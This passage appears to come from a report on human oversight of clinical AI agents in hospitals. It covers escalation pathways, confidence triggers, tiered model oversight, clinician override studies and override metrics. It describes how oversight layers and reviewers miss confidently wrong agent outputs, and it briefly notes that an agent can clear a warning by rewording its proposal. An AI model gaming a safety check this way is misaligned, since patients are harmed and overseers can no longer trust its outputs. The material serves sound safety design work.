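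4. **Message.** The reviewer needs the proposed action, the reason for the flag, the original evidence and its age, the current status of the action, and the decision required. "Potassium 5.8 at 07:50, agent reported 3.8, spironolactone increase on hold, confirm or cancel by 10:00" is far more useful than "Safety alert: please review". When messages are poor, reviewers spend most of their time searching the chart.
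5. **Deadline.** The hospital should base the deadline on how soon harm could occur. Chest pain may allow minutes, and a missing form may allow a day. A deadline is too long if reviewers meet it and patients still come to harm.
6. **Acknowledgement.** A delivery receipt shows only that a message reached a device. A named acknowledgement shows that a person has taken the case. Delivered messages with no name beside them are an early sign of trouble.
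7. **Backup reviewer.** If nobody acknowledges the case partway through the deadline, the software contacts a second person, and then the senior physician on call. The failure to look for is a backup who receives the case when the deadline has almost passed, or who is busy with the same queue.
8. **Decision.** The reviewer approves, changes or cancels the action, or asks for more information, and records why. An entry that reads "reviewed" beside an order that is still pending means that nobody has decided.
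9. **Closure.** The case stays open until someone confirms that the decision took effect, for example that the pharmacy received the corrected dose or the patient answered the phone. If staff close cases without this check, some unsafe orders will remain active under a closed flag.

The outcome of an escalated case can depend on who reviews it, even when all the reviewers are qualified. In the home-monitoring study by Kim and colleagues, one clinician classed 0.8% of readings as emergencies and another classed 16%. A hospital should therefore compare decisions across shifts, because the response to the same flag might vary from an urgent call to no action.

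ClinGuard's design builds part of this pathway into the software. Wu and colleagues require every workflow to name an owner and an escalation route, and the software rejects a workflow specification that omits either. It also tracks each task until it is closed and escalates again if the task stalls. These rules cannot ensure the named person is at work, so the hospital still has to check the route against the staff rota.

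A mental health service in the United States already runs a simpler pathway. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that therapy clients used between sessions in 352,649 conversations. A separate language model reads each client message while the coach prepares its reply. If the message suggests serious danger, such as active suicidal thoughts, the software pauses the conversation and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. It also displays a crisis line so that the client has someone to call even if the therapist is asleep.

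The real-time safety model checks the client's messages for signs of danger, so it could miss a harmful reply to an ordinary message. Another model scores every conversation for quality, and clinicians review a selection that includes a random sample of unflagged conversations. Clinicians found that the safety model was interrupting people with panic-like symptoms and sending them to crisis resources unnecessarily. The company adjusted the thresholds. Scult and colleagues report that this reduced the interruptions without weakening detection of real danger. Three of the paper's five authors work for the company.

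### Choosing the trigger

Each trigger has a characteristic blind spot.

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The agent reports 60% confidence in a dose | Errors that the agent makes confidently |
| High clinical risk | Any change to a blood thinner | Serious errors in tasks that look routine |
| Rule violation | A spironolactone increase when potassium is above 5.0 | Problems without a rule, and wrong values that satisfy one |
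| Disagreement between systems | Two models give different diagnoses | Errors that both models make |
| Request from a patient or clinician | A patient asks to speak to a nurse | Problems that nobody has noticed |

Confidence is attractive because the software can measure it in every case, but the usual measures are poor. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on stored cases. A small language model worked through 551 acute-care consultations, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis, and was right in 84% of them. The researchers then used each measure to choose the half of the diagnoses that a hospital would accept without review.

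When diagnoses were accepted based on the probability that the model assigned to its own words, 89.8% of them were correct. Asking the model to state its confidence worked badly because it gave more than 60% of cases a score of either 1.0 or 0.95, so the cutoff for the top half fell inside a large group of tied cases.

Running each consultation five times and accepting only consistent diagnoses raised the share that were correct to 98.9%, but took five times as much computation. A method that needed less computation did equally well. The researchers had the same model rate whether the evidence it had collected was enough to support any diagnosis, with its earlier reasoning and diagnosis hidden. This sent 96.6% of the wrong diagnoses to a clinician.

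Neither method works everywhere. When records lacked key imaging results or included many unusual cancers, the model could give the same wrong diagnosis on every run. Qiu and colleagues therefore propose testing each method on local cases first, and sending every case to a clinician if neither reaches the target of 95% correct. Agreement between repeated runs of one model is thus weak grounds for an oversight layer to withhold a case from review.

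A hospital will usually need several triggers. It could send a person every proposal that might kill a patient, whatever the software's confidence, and use confidence to select among the rest. When a patient or clinician asks for a person to review a case, the software should always escalate it, because it cannot reliably judge that the request is mistaken. Each extra trigger adds flags, and the hospital should estimate the total in shadow mode before it sets staffing.

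### Tiered Agentic Oversight

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the home-monitoring researchers) describes a system in which groups of language models decide when a case needs closer scrutiny. The system, called TAO, imitates how a nurse refers a case to a physician and a physician refers it to a specialist. Each agent is a language model instructed to play one of these roles.

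1. A recruiter model reads the case and lists the expertise it needs, such as cardiology or pharmacy.
2. A router model assigns each expert to one of three tiers, with at most three agents in the first, two in the second and one in the third.
3. Each agent in the lowest tier gives a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score from 0 to 1, its reasoning, and a yes or no on escalation.
4. If any agent votes yes, or the tier agrees on escalation after discussion, the case goes forward to the next tier.
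5. The next tier can accept the case or return it with feedback.
6. When the case stops moving up, a final model reads all the opinions and writes the decision. The system can also request human review.

A case that raises no concern in the first tier never reaches the others, so the quality of that tier limits the whole system. In experiments, removing the first-tier agents reduced safety scores more than removing those in either of the other tiers. Putting the strongest models in the first tier worked almost as well as using them throughout. A hospital may therefore do better to screen cases with its best model than to screen with its cheapest and save the best for difficult cases.

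With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, TAO outscored ten alternatives on all five safety benchmarks, although some margins were small. It responded appropriately to 64.6% of prompts designed to provoke medical errors, compared with 60.6% for the best alternative. On a triage benchmark, it scored 62.0% compared with 57.1%. That benchmark measures whether a choice matches a specified ethical principle, such as fairness, not whether a patient receives care in time.

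TAO answered these prompts itself and did not supervise a separate clinical agent, so the scores do not measure its sensitivity as an oversight layer. In a test with a smaller Gemini model, it also took an average of 19 seconds per case, far longer than ADVOCATE's one-second limit.

#### Why confident agents asked for human review

TAO's requests for human review tended to come with higher confidence scores from its agents. When it requested review despite confidence above about 0.90, it had mostly rated the case as high or critical risk. Kim and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but the score measures an agent's confidence in its risk assessment. An agent can be 95% confident that a case is dangerous, which is a good reason to call a doctor. A hospital that escalated only low-confidence cases would leave these dangerous cases with the software.

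This finding describes when TAO requested help, but not whether those were the right cases. Six doctors reviewed 20 triage scenarios and rated how necessary human oversight was. Their average ratings were moderately reliable, at 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their agreement on whether the system had correctly identified the safety risks was no better than chance. The question about oversight stated that the system had recommended it, so the doctors' answers cannot show how often TAO failed to request help when it was needed.

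Expert feedback raised TAO's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. If accuracy was measured on the 20 scenarios, that is four more correct answers, which is encouraging but too few to predict how well handing cases over to doctors would work in a hospital.

### When the model assesses itself

Roy (2026), in *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, proposes a different arrangement, in which the clinical model monitors itself and calls for a person. The design has four layers of self-assessment:

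- **Uncertainty:** how unsure the model is of its prediction.
- **Context:** whether the prediction fits the clinical situation and has an adequate explanation.
- **Ethics and proxies:** whether the model is pursuing a measurable stand-in for the real goal, or breaching an ethical standard.
- **Governance:** enforcement of human command over the decision.

Roy gives a conceptual design and a mathematical description but leaves testing in clinical settings to later work. TAO has benchmark results, but neither system has evidence from live care.

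The two designs would miss different errors. Suppose an agent confidently misreads a potassium of 5.8 as 3.8. Because its uncertainty is low, the first of Roy's layers would not escalate the case to a person. The context layer might detect the patient's kidney disease, but it could be using the same misread value. TAO's agents might escalate because spironolactone is risky for such a patient. But if they saw only the original agent's summary, they could all rate the risk as low and end the review in the first tier.

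Suppose the agent cannot tell whether a mild rash is a reaction to a new drug. Roy's design would escalate the case because of this uncertainty. TAO might keep it in the first tier because a mild rash looks low-risk, even though a few such rashes become dangerous.

Combining the designs would catch more of these cases, but it could still miss an error that looks routine and that the agent reports with high confidence. If the agent overlooks a patient's need for a follow-up scan, it has no uncertain answer to report and no risky action for another model to assess.

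### A route that bypasses the oversight layer

Staff and patients need a way to bypass the layer and report what it missed. A patient should be able to reach a person by phone or by pressing a button, and neither the clinical agent nor the layer should decide whether the request deserves an answer. The route has to work when both systems are down. The person who answers needs the authority to hold a pending action, or immediate access to someone who has it.

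Urgent requests and safety reports need separate handling. A nurse who sees a dangerous order wants it stopped immediately. A pharmacist who notices that the agent keeps missing the same drug interaction is reporting a pattern, which the quality team can investigate over several days. Both the request and the report should include the run identifier so that investigators can find the output the layer passed.

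Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, had such a reporting system when it introduced AI Consult, an AI safety tool that checks the work of human clinicians rather than the output of another AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 safety reports from the ten-week study. In three of these cases, the clinician had AI Consult, but the tool did not suggest a safer course. One of the three patients received a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy. A count of the tool's warnings could not have revealed these failures.

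Reports capture only a small share of errors. Penda received 12 reports in about 40,000 visits, but independent physicians who reviewed a sample of visits found treatment errors in a third of those where the tool's final rating for treatment was green (no concern). Many of those errors may have caused no visible harm, so nobody had a reason to report them. The hospital therefore needs random audits as well.

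Gaube and colleagues also suggest that a compliance officer could use patients' reports to require retraining of the model. That may protect later patients, but the patient calling now needs a quick answer. An urgent call should not join the same queue as the layer's flags, where it could wait for hours.

### Thirty flags at shift change

A reviewer can have enough time for an average day's flags and still fall dangerously behind when many arrive at once. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs a month, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag would need less than two hours for an average day's flags. But if 30 flags arrive together at 7:00 in the morning, each with a 30-minute deadline, she would finish only six by 7:30. The other 24 would be late, and she would finish the last at 9:30.

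| Remedy | Decided by 7:30 | Late | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 24 | Most cases miss the deadline. |
| Review the most dangerous first | 6 | 24 | The ranking may be wrong. |
| A backup joins at 7:10 | 10 | 20 | The backup leaves other work. |
| Two reviewers from 7:00 | 12 | 18 | The hospital pays for more staff time. |
| Five reviewers from 7:00 | 30 | 0 | Four extra people must be free at shift change. |
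| Narrow a rule, leaving 19 flags | 6 | 13 | The layer may miss a few more errors. |
| Spread the flags evenly over three hours | All within 30 minutes of arrival | 0 | Some proposals reach the reviewer later in the morning. |

If the flags come from the agent's scheduled morning review, the cheapest complete remedy is to spread them out. The hospital can have the agent review patients in groups, so that a flag arrives every six minutes. The reviewer then has a minute free after each one, although a few long cases would still create a short queue. Messages from patients can't be scheduled this way, because patients write when they feel ill. For those, the hospital could overlap the two shifts or have the outgoing reviewer stay until the queue is clear.

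Ranking doesn't change how many cases are reviewed late, but it can greatly reduce how many correctly flagged patients wait. If the layer's positive predictive value is 27%, as in the earlier example, about eight of the 30 flags are correct. In random order, fewer than two of those eight would be among the first six on average. With a perfect ranking, all of the first six would be correct flags, and the reviewer would finish the other two by 7:40. Real rankings are imperfect, so the reviewer should also be able to scan a one-line description of every case at the start.

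Two other changes would improve the figures but might not help patients. Extending the deadline to two and a half hours would let every case meet it, but this is safe only when the action is on hold and the patient can wait. Cutting each review to one minute would also clear the queue by 7:30, but the reviewer would probably stop reading the evidence.

### Unresolved warnings at Penda Health

At Penda, clinicians often leave even serious warnings unresolved. AI Consult reads a clinician's notes during the visit and returns green for no concern, yellow for advice, or red for a safety-critical problem. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning, which appears as a pop-up, but can then continue without changing anything.

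The 2025 study compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without the tool. For the clinicians without it, the software ran in shadow mode, so Penda could see which warnings they would have received. The study's main measure of use was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one category was still red at its final check.

At the start, this rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the warnings were changing very little. A clinic that looked only at the clinicians with the tool might have missed this, because most of their visits ended without a red warning. Later, the rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

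Penda made several changes between those measurements:

- **Speed.** Responses had slowed when many clinicians used the tool at once, so engineers rebuilt it to answer in under three seconds on average.
- **Timing.** Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy. Penda coached them to write during the visit, while they could still change the treatment.
- **Support.** Colleagues who used the tool well explained its strengths and limits and gave weekly feedback.
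- **Personal results.** Each clinician saw their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with their colleagues' rates.

The changes overlapped, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. Among the clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates, early improvement partly reversed towards the end.

One infant's death shows why a hospital needs to record whether clinicians acknowledge warnings. The infant arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the tool produced several red warnings that recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Penda could not determine whether the clinician saw them, because at the time red warnings were not reliably visible and the software did not track acknowledgement.

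During the main study period, independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt.

A later randomised trial in the same network also found no clear benefit for patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment, the estimate favoured the tool but was compatible with no effect. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

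A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red warnings and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 of the 1,000 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, so they did not fully follow at least 723 of those 918. The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so the result is consistent with Penda's earlier experience that accurate warnings are not enough.

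These rates may not carry over to an oversight layer. A Penda clinician receives criticism of her own decision while the patient is in the room. A reviewer checking an AI agent's proposal may find it easier to reject, but may also know less about the patient.

### Measuring ineffective interventions

To measure ineffective interventions, a hospital has to follow correct flags until the patient is safe or the chance to help has passed. In the earlier example, the layer flags 180 of the 200 unsafe outputs in a month. Suppose a review finds the following:

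| What happened to the correct flag | Number |
|---|---|
| The reviewer never received it | 9 |
| It arrived, but nobody opened it before the deadline | 18 |
| The reviewer opened it in time but left the unsafe output unchanged | 21 |
| The reviewer changed the output, but the correction was wrong | 12 |
| The right correction took effect in time | 120 |

Sixty of the 180 correct flags were ineffective. The layer's sensitivity is 90%, but the layer and the staff together corrected only 120 of the 200 unsafe outputs, or 60%. The hospital should report both figures, because improving the layer's sensitivity would not help the 60 patients whose correct flags were ineffective. The remedy depends on why the flag failed. Undelivered flags need a technical repair, and unopened ones need better staffing. If staff opened a flag but left the output unchanged, the message may have been unclear.

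Poursoltan and colleagues list measures that could go in such a table, including delivery and acknowledgement, time to action, time to correction, and missed or delayed escalations. They also ask whether staff find errors while correction is still possible. The hospital should therefore measure time from when the agent produces the unsafe output. If it measures from when the reviewer opens the case, a flag that waited all weekend could be recorded as handled in five minutes.

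A cleared warning is weak evidence that the problem was corrected, because a clinician can sometimes clear one by adding a sentence to the notes, and an agent can sometimes clear one by rewording its proposal. For a random sample of correct warnings, someone should check the final order and what happened to the patient over the following days.

The hospital also needs to know what would have happened without the flag, because staff catch some errors unaided. Penda could estimate this from the clinicians who did not see the warnings generated for their cases. A hospital could collect similar data before launch by hiding the layer's flags from doctors while a doctor still has to approve the agent's proposals. If doctors correct 70% of the unsafe proposals without flags and 75% with them, the flags have added only five percentage points. While the flags are hidden, a separate safety reviewer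 should see any that suggest immediate danger, and the hospital should analyse those cases separately.

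## Whether clinicians can override the system in practice

The EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. This protects patients only if those people can tell which outputs are wrong, and several experiments suggest that clinicians often cannot.

Clinicians can also make the mistake of rejecting a correct output. According to *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, the European Parliament proposed during negotiations over the Act that overseers should not interfere where doing so would increase risk or harm performance. The final Article 14 has no such exception. It would have been hard to follow anyway, because clinicians would have needed to know when interfering would do harm, and with that knowledge they would already know when to override.

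### Overriding a block, a pass or both systems

**Overriding a block** releases an output that the oversight layer stopped. The block alerts the clinician to the case and comes with a reason she can check. If the reason is a missing screening form and she has the faxed copy, she can easily decide to override the block.

**Overriding a pass** means stopping an output that the layer let through. No alert prompts the clinician to look, so she has to find the problem herself. But a pass may cover very little. ClinGuard, for example, gives no clinical advice, so a doctor who would rather send a patient home than to a nursing facility isn't contradicting it.

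**Overriding both systems** means rejecting a clinical judgement that the agent made and the layer reviewed and endorsed. Suppose an agent raises a patient's furosemide dose because he has gained 2 kg, and the layer researches the case and agrees. The doctor suspects that he weighed himself in his winter boots. To override the change, she has to trust her suspicion over two written explanations, and if she is wrong, the log will record that she ignored both.

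Agreement between a clinician and an AI may be weaker evidence than it seems. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft in which 70 physicians worked through written cases with an AI. When the AI was given the physician's three diagnoses before answering, it repeated all three in 48% of cases. When it answered first, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in only 3%. This was an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, but it suggests that an oversight layer should assess a case before it receives the agent's answer.

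In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs a month, suppose a clinician reviews every output without being influenced by the layer, and correctly judges 80% of the unsafe outputs and 95% of the sound ones.

| | Releases an output that the layer flagged | Stops an output that the layer passed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician is right | 466 | 16 |
| Clinician is wrong | 36 | 466 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 93% | 3% |

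The clinician is equally skilled in both columns. The results differ because the layer has already removed most of the unsafe outputs from the group it passes. The 16 errors she caught in that group are ones the layer missed, and she would not have caught them if she had stopped overriding passes, as a manager who saw these figures might tell her to do. Stopping about 30 outputs to find each error is reasonable if a stop means a five-minute check, but not if it means cancelling the treatment. Clinicians therefore need a quick way to pause an output before they are sure it is wrong.

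A clinician is probably less likely to recognise an error when both systems have judged the same clinical question, because errors that survive two checks tend to be plausible. If she recognised only 30% of them, about one in 80 of her objections would be right.

### Physicians and a failing heart-sound AI

In a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026, Schlicker and colleagues tested whether physicians notice when an AI stops working. They gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises the results.

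Only 12.5% of them, or six physicians, volunteered that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, the share rose to 37.5%.

In the last block the AI was always wrong, so physicians who got 58% of the answers right must have rejected its advice at least that often. Many corrected individual answers without concluding that the system had failed. In a hospital, correcting one answer protects that patient, but later patients are still exposed until someone reports the failure.

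The study also tested *cognitive forcing*, a common remedy in which the physician records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. It did not improve performance. In the last block, physicians who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study had 48 physicians, so chance may explain part of that gap, but the result does not support the idea that judging first is enough. Bihorac notes that a recent review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* still recommends cognitive forcing, and she regards the question of patient safety as open. Recording a first judgement still lets the hospital see how often the AI changed a clinician's mind and whether the change was for the better.

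The findings come from a laboratory task that tested a single skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, which could confuse a physician whatever the AI advised. The failure was more abrupt than most failures in practice, but abrupt failures should be easier to notice than gradual ones, so this difference is little reason to expect clinicians to do better in a hospital.

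A group of clinicians may be more likely than an individual to report a failure. If each clinician has a 12.5% chance of reporting a failure unprompted, and their chances are independent, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 20 will report it. The hospital benefits only if somebody reads a report and takes it seriously, even if the other 19 clinicians have noticed nothing.

#### Training and explanations

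Physicians trained to evaluate AI answers can still be misled by bad advice. Bihorac describes a trial in Lahore by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in which all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases with an AI available. Physicians whose AI gave accurate suggestions throughout averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 73.3% for those whose AI gave three flawed suggestions. Since everyone took the course, the trial can't show how much the course helped.

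One planted error cited a muscle test whose results the physicians had never received. An oversight layer could catch this automatically by checking whether each cited test exists in the record, as ClinGuard's evidence gate is meant to do.

Explanations may not help much either. In a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, which Bihorac also describes, 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which areas of the X-ray the model had used did little to restore it. Hospitals using an oversight layer that displays its reasons beside each verdict should expect the same problem until testing shows otherwise.

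Physicians had trouble overriding computer advice long before language models. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* cites 2004 research in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

### What doctors missed in discharge summaries

An October 2026 trial in a children's emergency department shows that the type of error matters. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers randomised 153 children to discharge documents either assembled by staff from standard templates or drafted by a language model for a doctor to check. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

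Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were not signing everything unread. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added. But the model had also wrongly expanded 22 medical abbreviations, and the doctors caught only six.

The doctor who saw the child will probably notice an invented symptom, which has no basis in the chart. A wrongly expanded abbreviation does have a source there, so it may be easier to miss. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, and a reader who sees a fluent phrase where she expected one may never check the original letters. Software can compare every expansion with the original abbreviation. An oversight layer may therefore help most if the hospital gives it the checks that doctors do badly and leaves doctors the errors they already catch.

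Reviewers rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. AI drafted 58 of those records, so by the rule of three used earlier for audits, the true rate for AI-drafted records could still be as high as about 5%. Families understood the two kinds of document equally well. The trial took place at one centre and did not follow the children's health after discharge.

### Whether a "checked" label makes reviewers less careful

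An oversight layer could make these misses more common if clinicians read a draft less carefully when they see that a machine has checked it. The closest evidence comes from a small test of flags, which differ from a label marking a draft as free of problems.

*CARE* (2026) presents a tool that flags information an AI-written summary may have left out. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, some with the flags and some without, and highlighted whatever they thought was missing. They highlighted an average of 33.2 items per document without the flags and 33.6 with them, and took about 11 minutes either way, so the flags did not make these three clinicians visibly less thorough.

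That is mildly reassuring, but a flag signals a possible problem, whereas a "checked" label suggests there is none. The clinicians were also doing a benchmark task, with nobody waiting for them.

A hospital can test its own label by planting errors in training copies of records and showing the label to a random half of the reviewers. If reviewers normally catch 60% of the errors and the label cuts this to 45%, the hospital would need about 170 planted errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. It could also change the label to something like "Potassium and kidney function checked against laboratory results; need for the drug not assessed", so that the clinician knows what she still has to judge.

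### The dispute over the clinician in the loop

In *Clinician in the loop*, a May 2026 *BMJ* article, Toro-Tobon and colleagues reject the use of clinicians as a failsafe and argue that it shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In their example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. She has the right to override the flag, but accepting it is easier and safer for her, even though the patient may then have a needless biopsy. To override it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI proves right.

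*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, *Lancet*, June 2026) goes further. According to its summary, human oversight is more symbolic than protective, partly because a single reviewer cannot detect some harms to disadvantaged groups. In the Bern data, for example, the circulatory-failure warnings were less accurate in women, but no doctor at one bedside could have seen this.

Legal scholar W. Nicholson Price argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) that research shows clinicians are poorly prepared to oversee medical AI. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* sets out his remedies. In the short term, he recommends that hospitals give clinicians narrow, clearly defined checking roles, with training and monitoring to support them. In the long term, he wants regulators to test whether AI works safely with minimal clinician oversight,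 and experts to audit random samples of its decisions.

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen accept that a clinician's presence is not enough, but they still think human judgement can protect patients. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, their commentary names four conditions:

- knowledge of the system;
- time to assess its outputs;
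- authority to challenge its recommendations;
- practical ability to intervene.

They want organisations to build these into every stage of a system's life, from purchase to retirement, so that safety does not depend on individual vigilance.

Both sides object to leaving safety to a busy doctor, but they disagree about whether a well-supported doctor would catch enough errors. The heart-sound study supports the critics, because physicians were free to reject the AI's answers and most still did not recognise that it had failed. The discharge trial partly supports each side, because doctors removed most of the invented statements but missed most of the wrong expansions. Price's narrow roles fit this evidence best. A hospital can ask clinicians to catch the errors that tests show they can catch, and use software and audits for the rest.

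Some critics would reduce the clinician's role because they think her interference makes results worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points to studies in which AI alone beat humans with access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that physicians often dismiss accurate advice in favour of their first impressions. These objections are serious when the clinician and the AI have the same information, as in a written test. On a ward, however, she may know something that neither the clinical AI nor the oversight layer does, such as that the patient was weighed with boots on. Her case for overriding is stronger when she can name such a fact than when she has only read the same evidence differently.

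### Checking the four conditions

Each condition can fail in a hospital whose policies look complete, so the hospital has to test them in use.

| Condition | What the hospital can check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Ask reviewers which data the layer cannot see, then test them on stored cases with planted errors. | Reviewers treat a pass as proof that the dose is right. |
| Time | Compare how long a careful review takes with the times in the log. | A review that needs five minutes usually takes 15 seconds. |
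| Authority | Ask nurses and junior doctors what they would do about a dangerous pass at night. | They would look for permission before stopping the order. |
| Practical ability | Have staff pause a test order, and follow it to the pharmacy. | The doctor's screen shows the order as paused, but the pharmacy can still dispense it. |

Planted errors give the most direct evidence of whether reviewers catch and override the system's mistakes. Neely recommends that any executive who relies on human review use them and also set limits beyond which the machine must defer. The planted errors should be of different kinds, because a reviewer who catches every invented symptom may still miss most wrong abbreviations. In live care, the software must stop each planted error from reaching the patient even if the reviewer approves it.

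Checking an AI draft instead of writing from scratch may save less time than hospitals expect. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* tested this with 17 eye doctors in Kyoto, using simulated records. Those who reviewed AI drafts finished each discharge summary about a minute sooner than those who wrote from scratch, but the uncertainty ranged from two and a half minutes saved to half a minute lost. If a hospital gives doctors more patients because it expects the agent to save time, they may not have enough time to check the drafts.

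*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians must be able to proceed safely when the system is unavailable. A doctor who no longer knows how to adjust furosemide without the agent can cancel its proposal but does not know what dose to order instead. The hospital can check for this by having clinicians manage a few stored cases without the software each year.

### Designing the override control

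Rejecting an output should take no more effort than accepting it. In many designs, the clinician can approve with one click but has to complete a form to refuse. A better design has a pause button that works immediately and lets the clinician give a reason later. The screen should show what will happen to the patient during the pause, since pausing can also cause harm.

Accepting a few high-risk orders should also take some effort. Before a doctor releases a spironolactone increase, the hospital could require her to enter the latest potassium value from the laboratory report. In the earlier case, she would have typed 5.8 and seen the problem. If every order required this step, staff would soon do it by habit, so the hospital should reserve it for errors that can kill. Releasing an output that the layer blocked for such an error, such as a tenfold overdose, could require a second clinician.

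The reason codes for dismissed flags help a hospital adjust its thresholds. Override codes also have to cover disagreements with the clinical output itself:

- **The clinician has information that the system lacked.** The hospital should ask whether the system could receive it in future.
- **The system used wrong or old data.** The technical team should look for other patients with the same fault.
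- **The clinician reads the same evidence differently.** A specialist should review a sample of these cases.
- **The patient chose otherwise.** The output may have been sound, so the case should not count as an error.
- **The clinician cannot judge the output.** The case should go to someone who can.

The last code matters for software such as the prostate-scan reader. Shojaei and colleagues want its users to send a case to a radiologist and record why if the image is poor or the result looks inconsistent with the image. Without that option, an unsure user has to choose between two decisions she cannot defend. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that patients should also be able to question an AI-mediated recommendation and obtain human review.

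#### Protection for staff who override

Clinicians will hesitate to override if they alone carry the risk. The Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 policy, quoted in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), states that the physician "should be held accountable for any harms that occur" from using AI. A physician who follows a wrong output can be held accountable under that policy, but she can at least show that her decision matched the output of two systems, a defence she would not have if she had overridden a correct output.

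A hospital can reduce this imbalance by committing in writing to judge each decision on the information available at the time. It can also keep individual override rates out of pay and disciplinary decisions. Complaints about an override can go to someone other than the agent's owner, whose service the override may have slowed. These protections should not cover a clinician who overrides without opening the record. Staff should also know that the hospital's promise cannot bind a court or a licensing board.

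#### Reviewing overrides in both directions

Reviewers need a random sample of accepted outputs as well as overridden ones. If they look only at overrides, they will miss cases where a clinician approved a dangerous dose and find only those where a clinician rejected good advice. They should sample flags and passes separately, because the same clinician's overrides can be 93% right in one group and 3% right in the other.

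The reviewers should not know at first what the clinician decided or how the patient fared, since a bad outcome can make a sound decision look careless. As with suspected misses, two people should judge each case independently, because one reviewer's opinion can mislead. In *OmitEHR* (2026), a study of software that looks for omissions in AI-written hospital summaries, two board-certified clinicians examined 250 possible omissions. At least one of them considered 141 clinically meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful, so they disagreed on 70, more than a quarter of the total.

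### Reading override rates

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists override rates among the measures a hospital should monitor after deployment. Override rates are easy to collect from the log, but very different wards can have the same rate. In the next table, clinicians on four invented wards each review 1,000 outputs.

| Ward | Unsafe outputs | Override rate | Unsafe outputs stopped | Sound outputs stopped | Unsafe outputs accepted |
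|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5% | 48 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 50 | 5% | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| C | 5 | 0.5% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 0.5% | 5 | 0 | 45 |

Wards A and B have the same override rate, but clinicians on ward A catch nearly every unsafe output, while those on ward B accept 45 of their 50 unsafe outputs. Wards C and D also have matching override rates, but ward C has a good agent and attentive clinicians, while clinicians on ward D accept 45 unsafe outputs. A manager who saw only the rates might praise both C and D for trusting the system.

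Counting edits has the same weakness. The doctors in the discharge trial changed 83% of the drafts and still missed 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviations.

The hospital should instead report the share of unsafe outputs that clinicians stop (sensitivity) and the share of sound outputs that they accept (specificity). It can estimate both from planted errors and the two-way sample. Price makes a related point in an interview with Michigan Law, where he calls for monitoring the human and the AI as one system.

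The override rate is still useful as an early signal. If it falls from 5% to 1% in the week after a vendor update, the agent may have improved, or the update may have moved the pause button to another screen. If it doubles for one drug on several wards at once, clinicians may each be correcting the same fault without realising it is widespread, as individual physicians did with the failing heart-sound AI. In either case, the hospital should review outputs from before and after the change, then decide whether the software or its users need attention.

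## Stopping the system and reversing its actions

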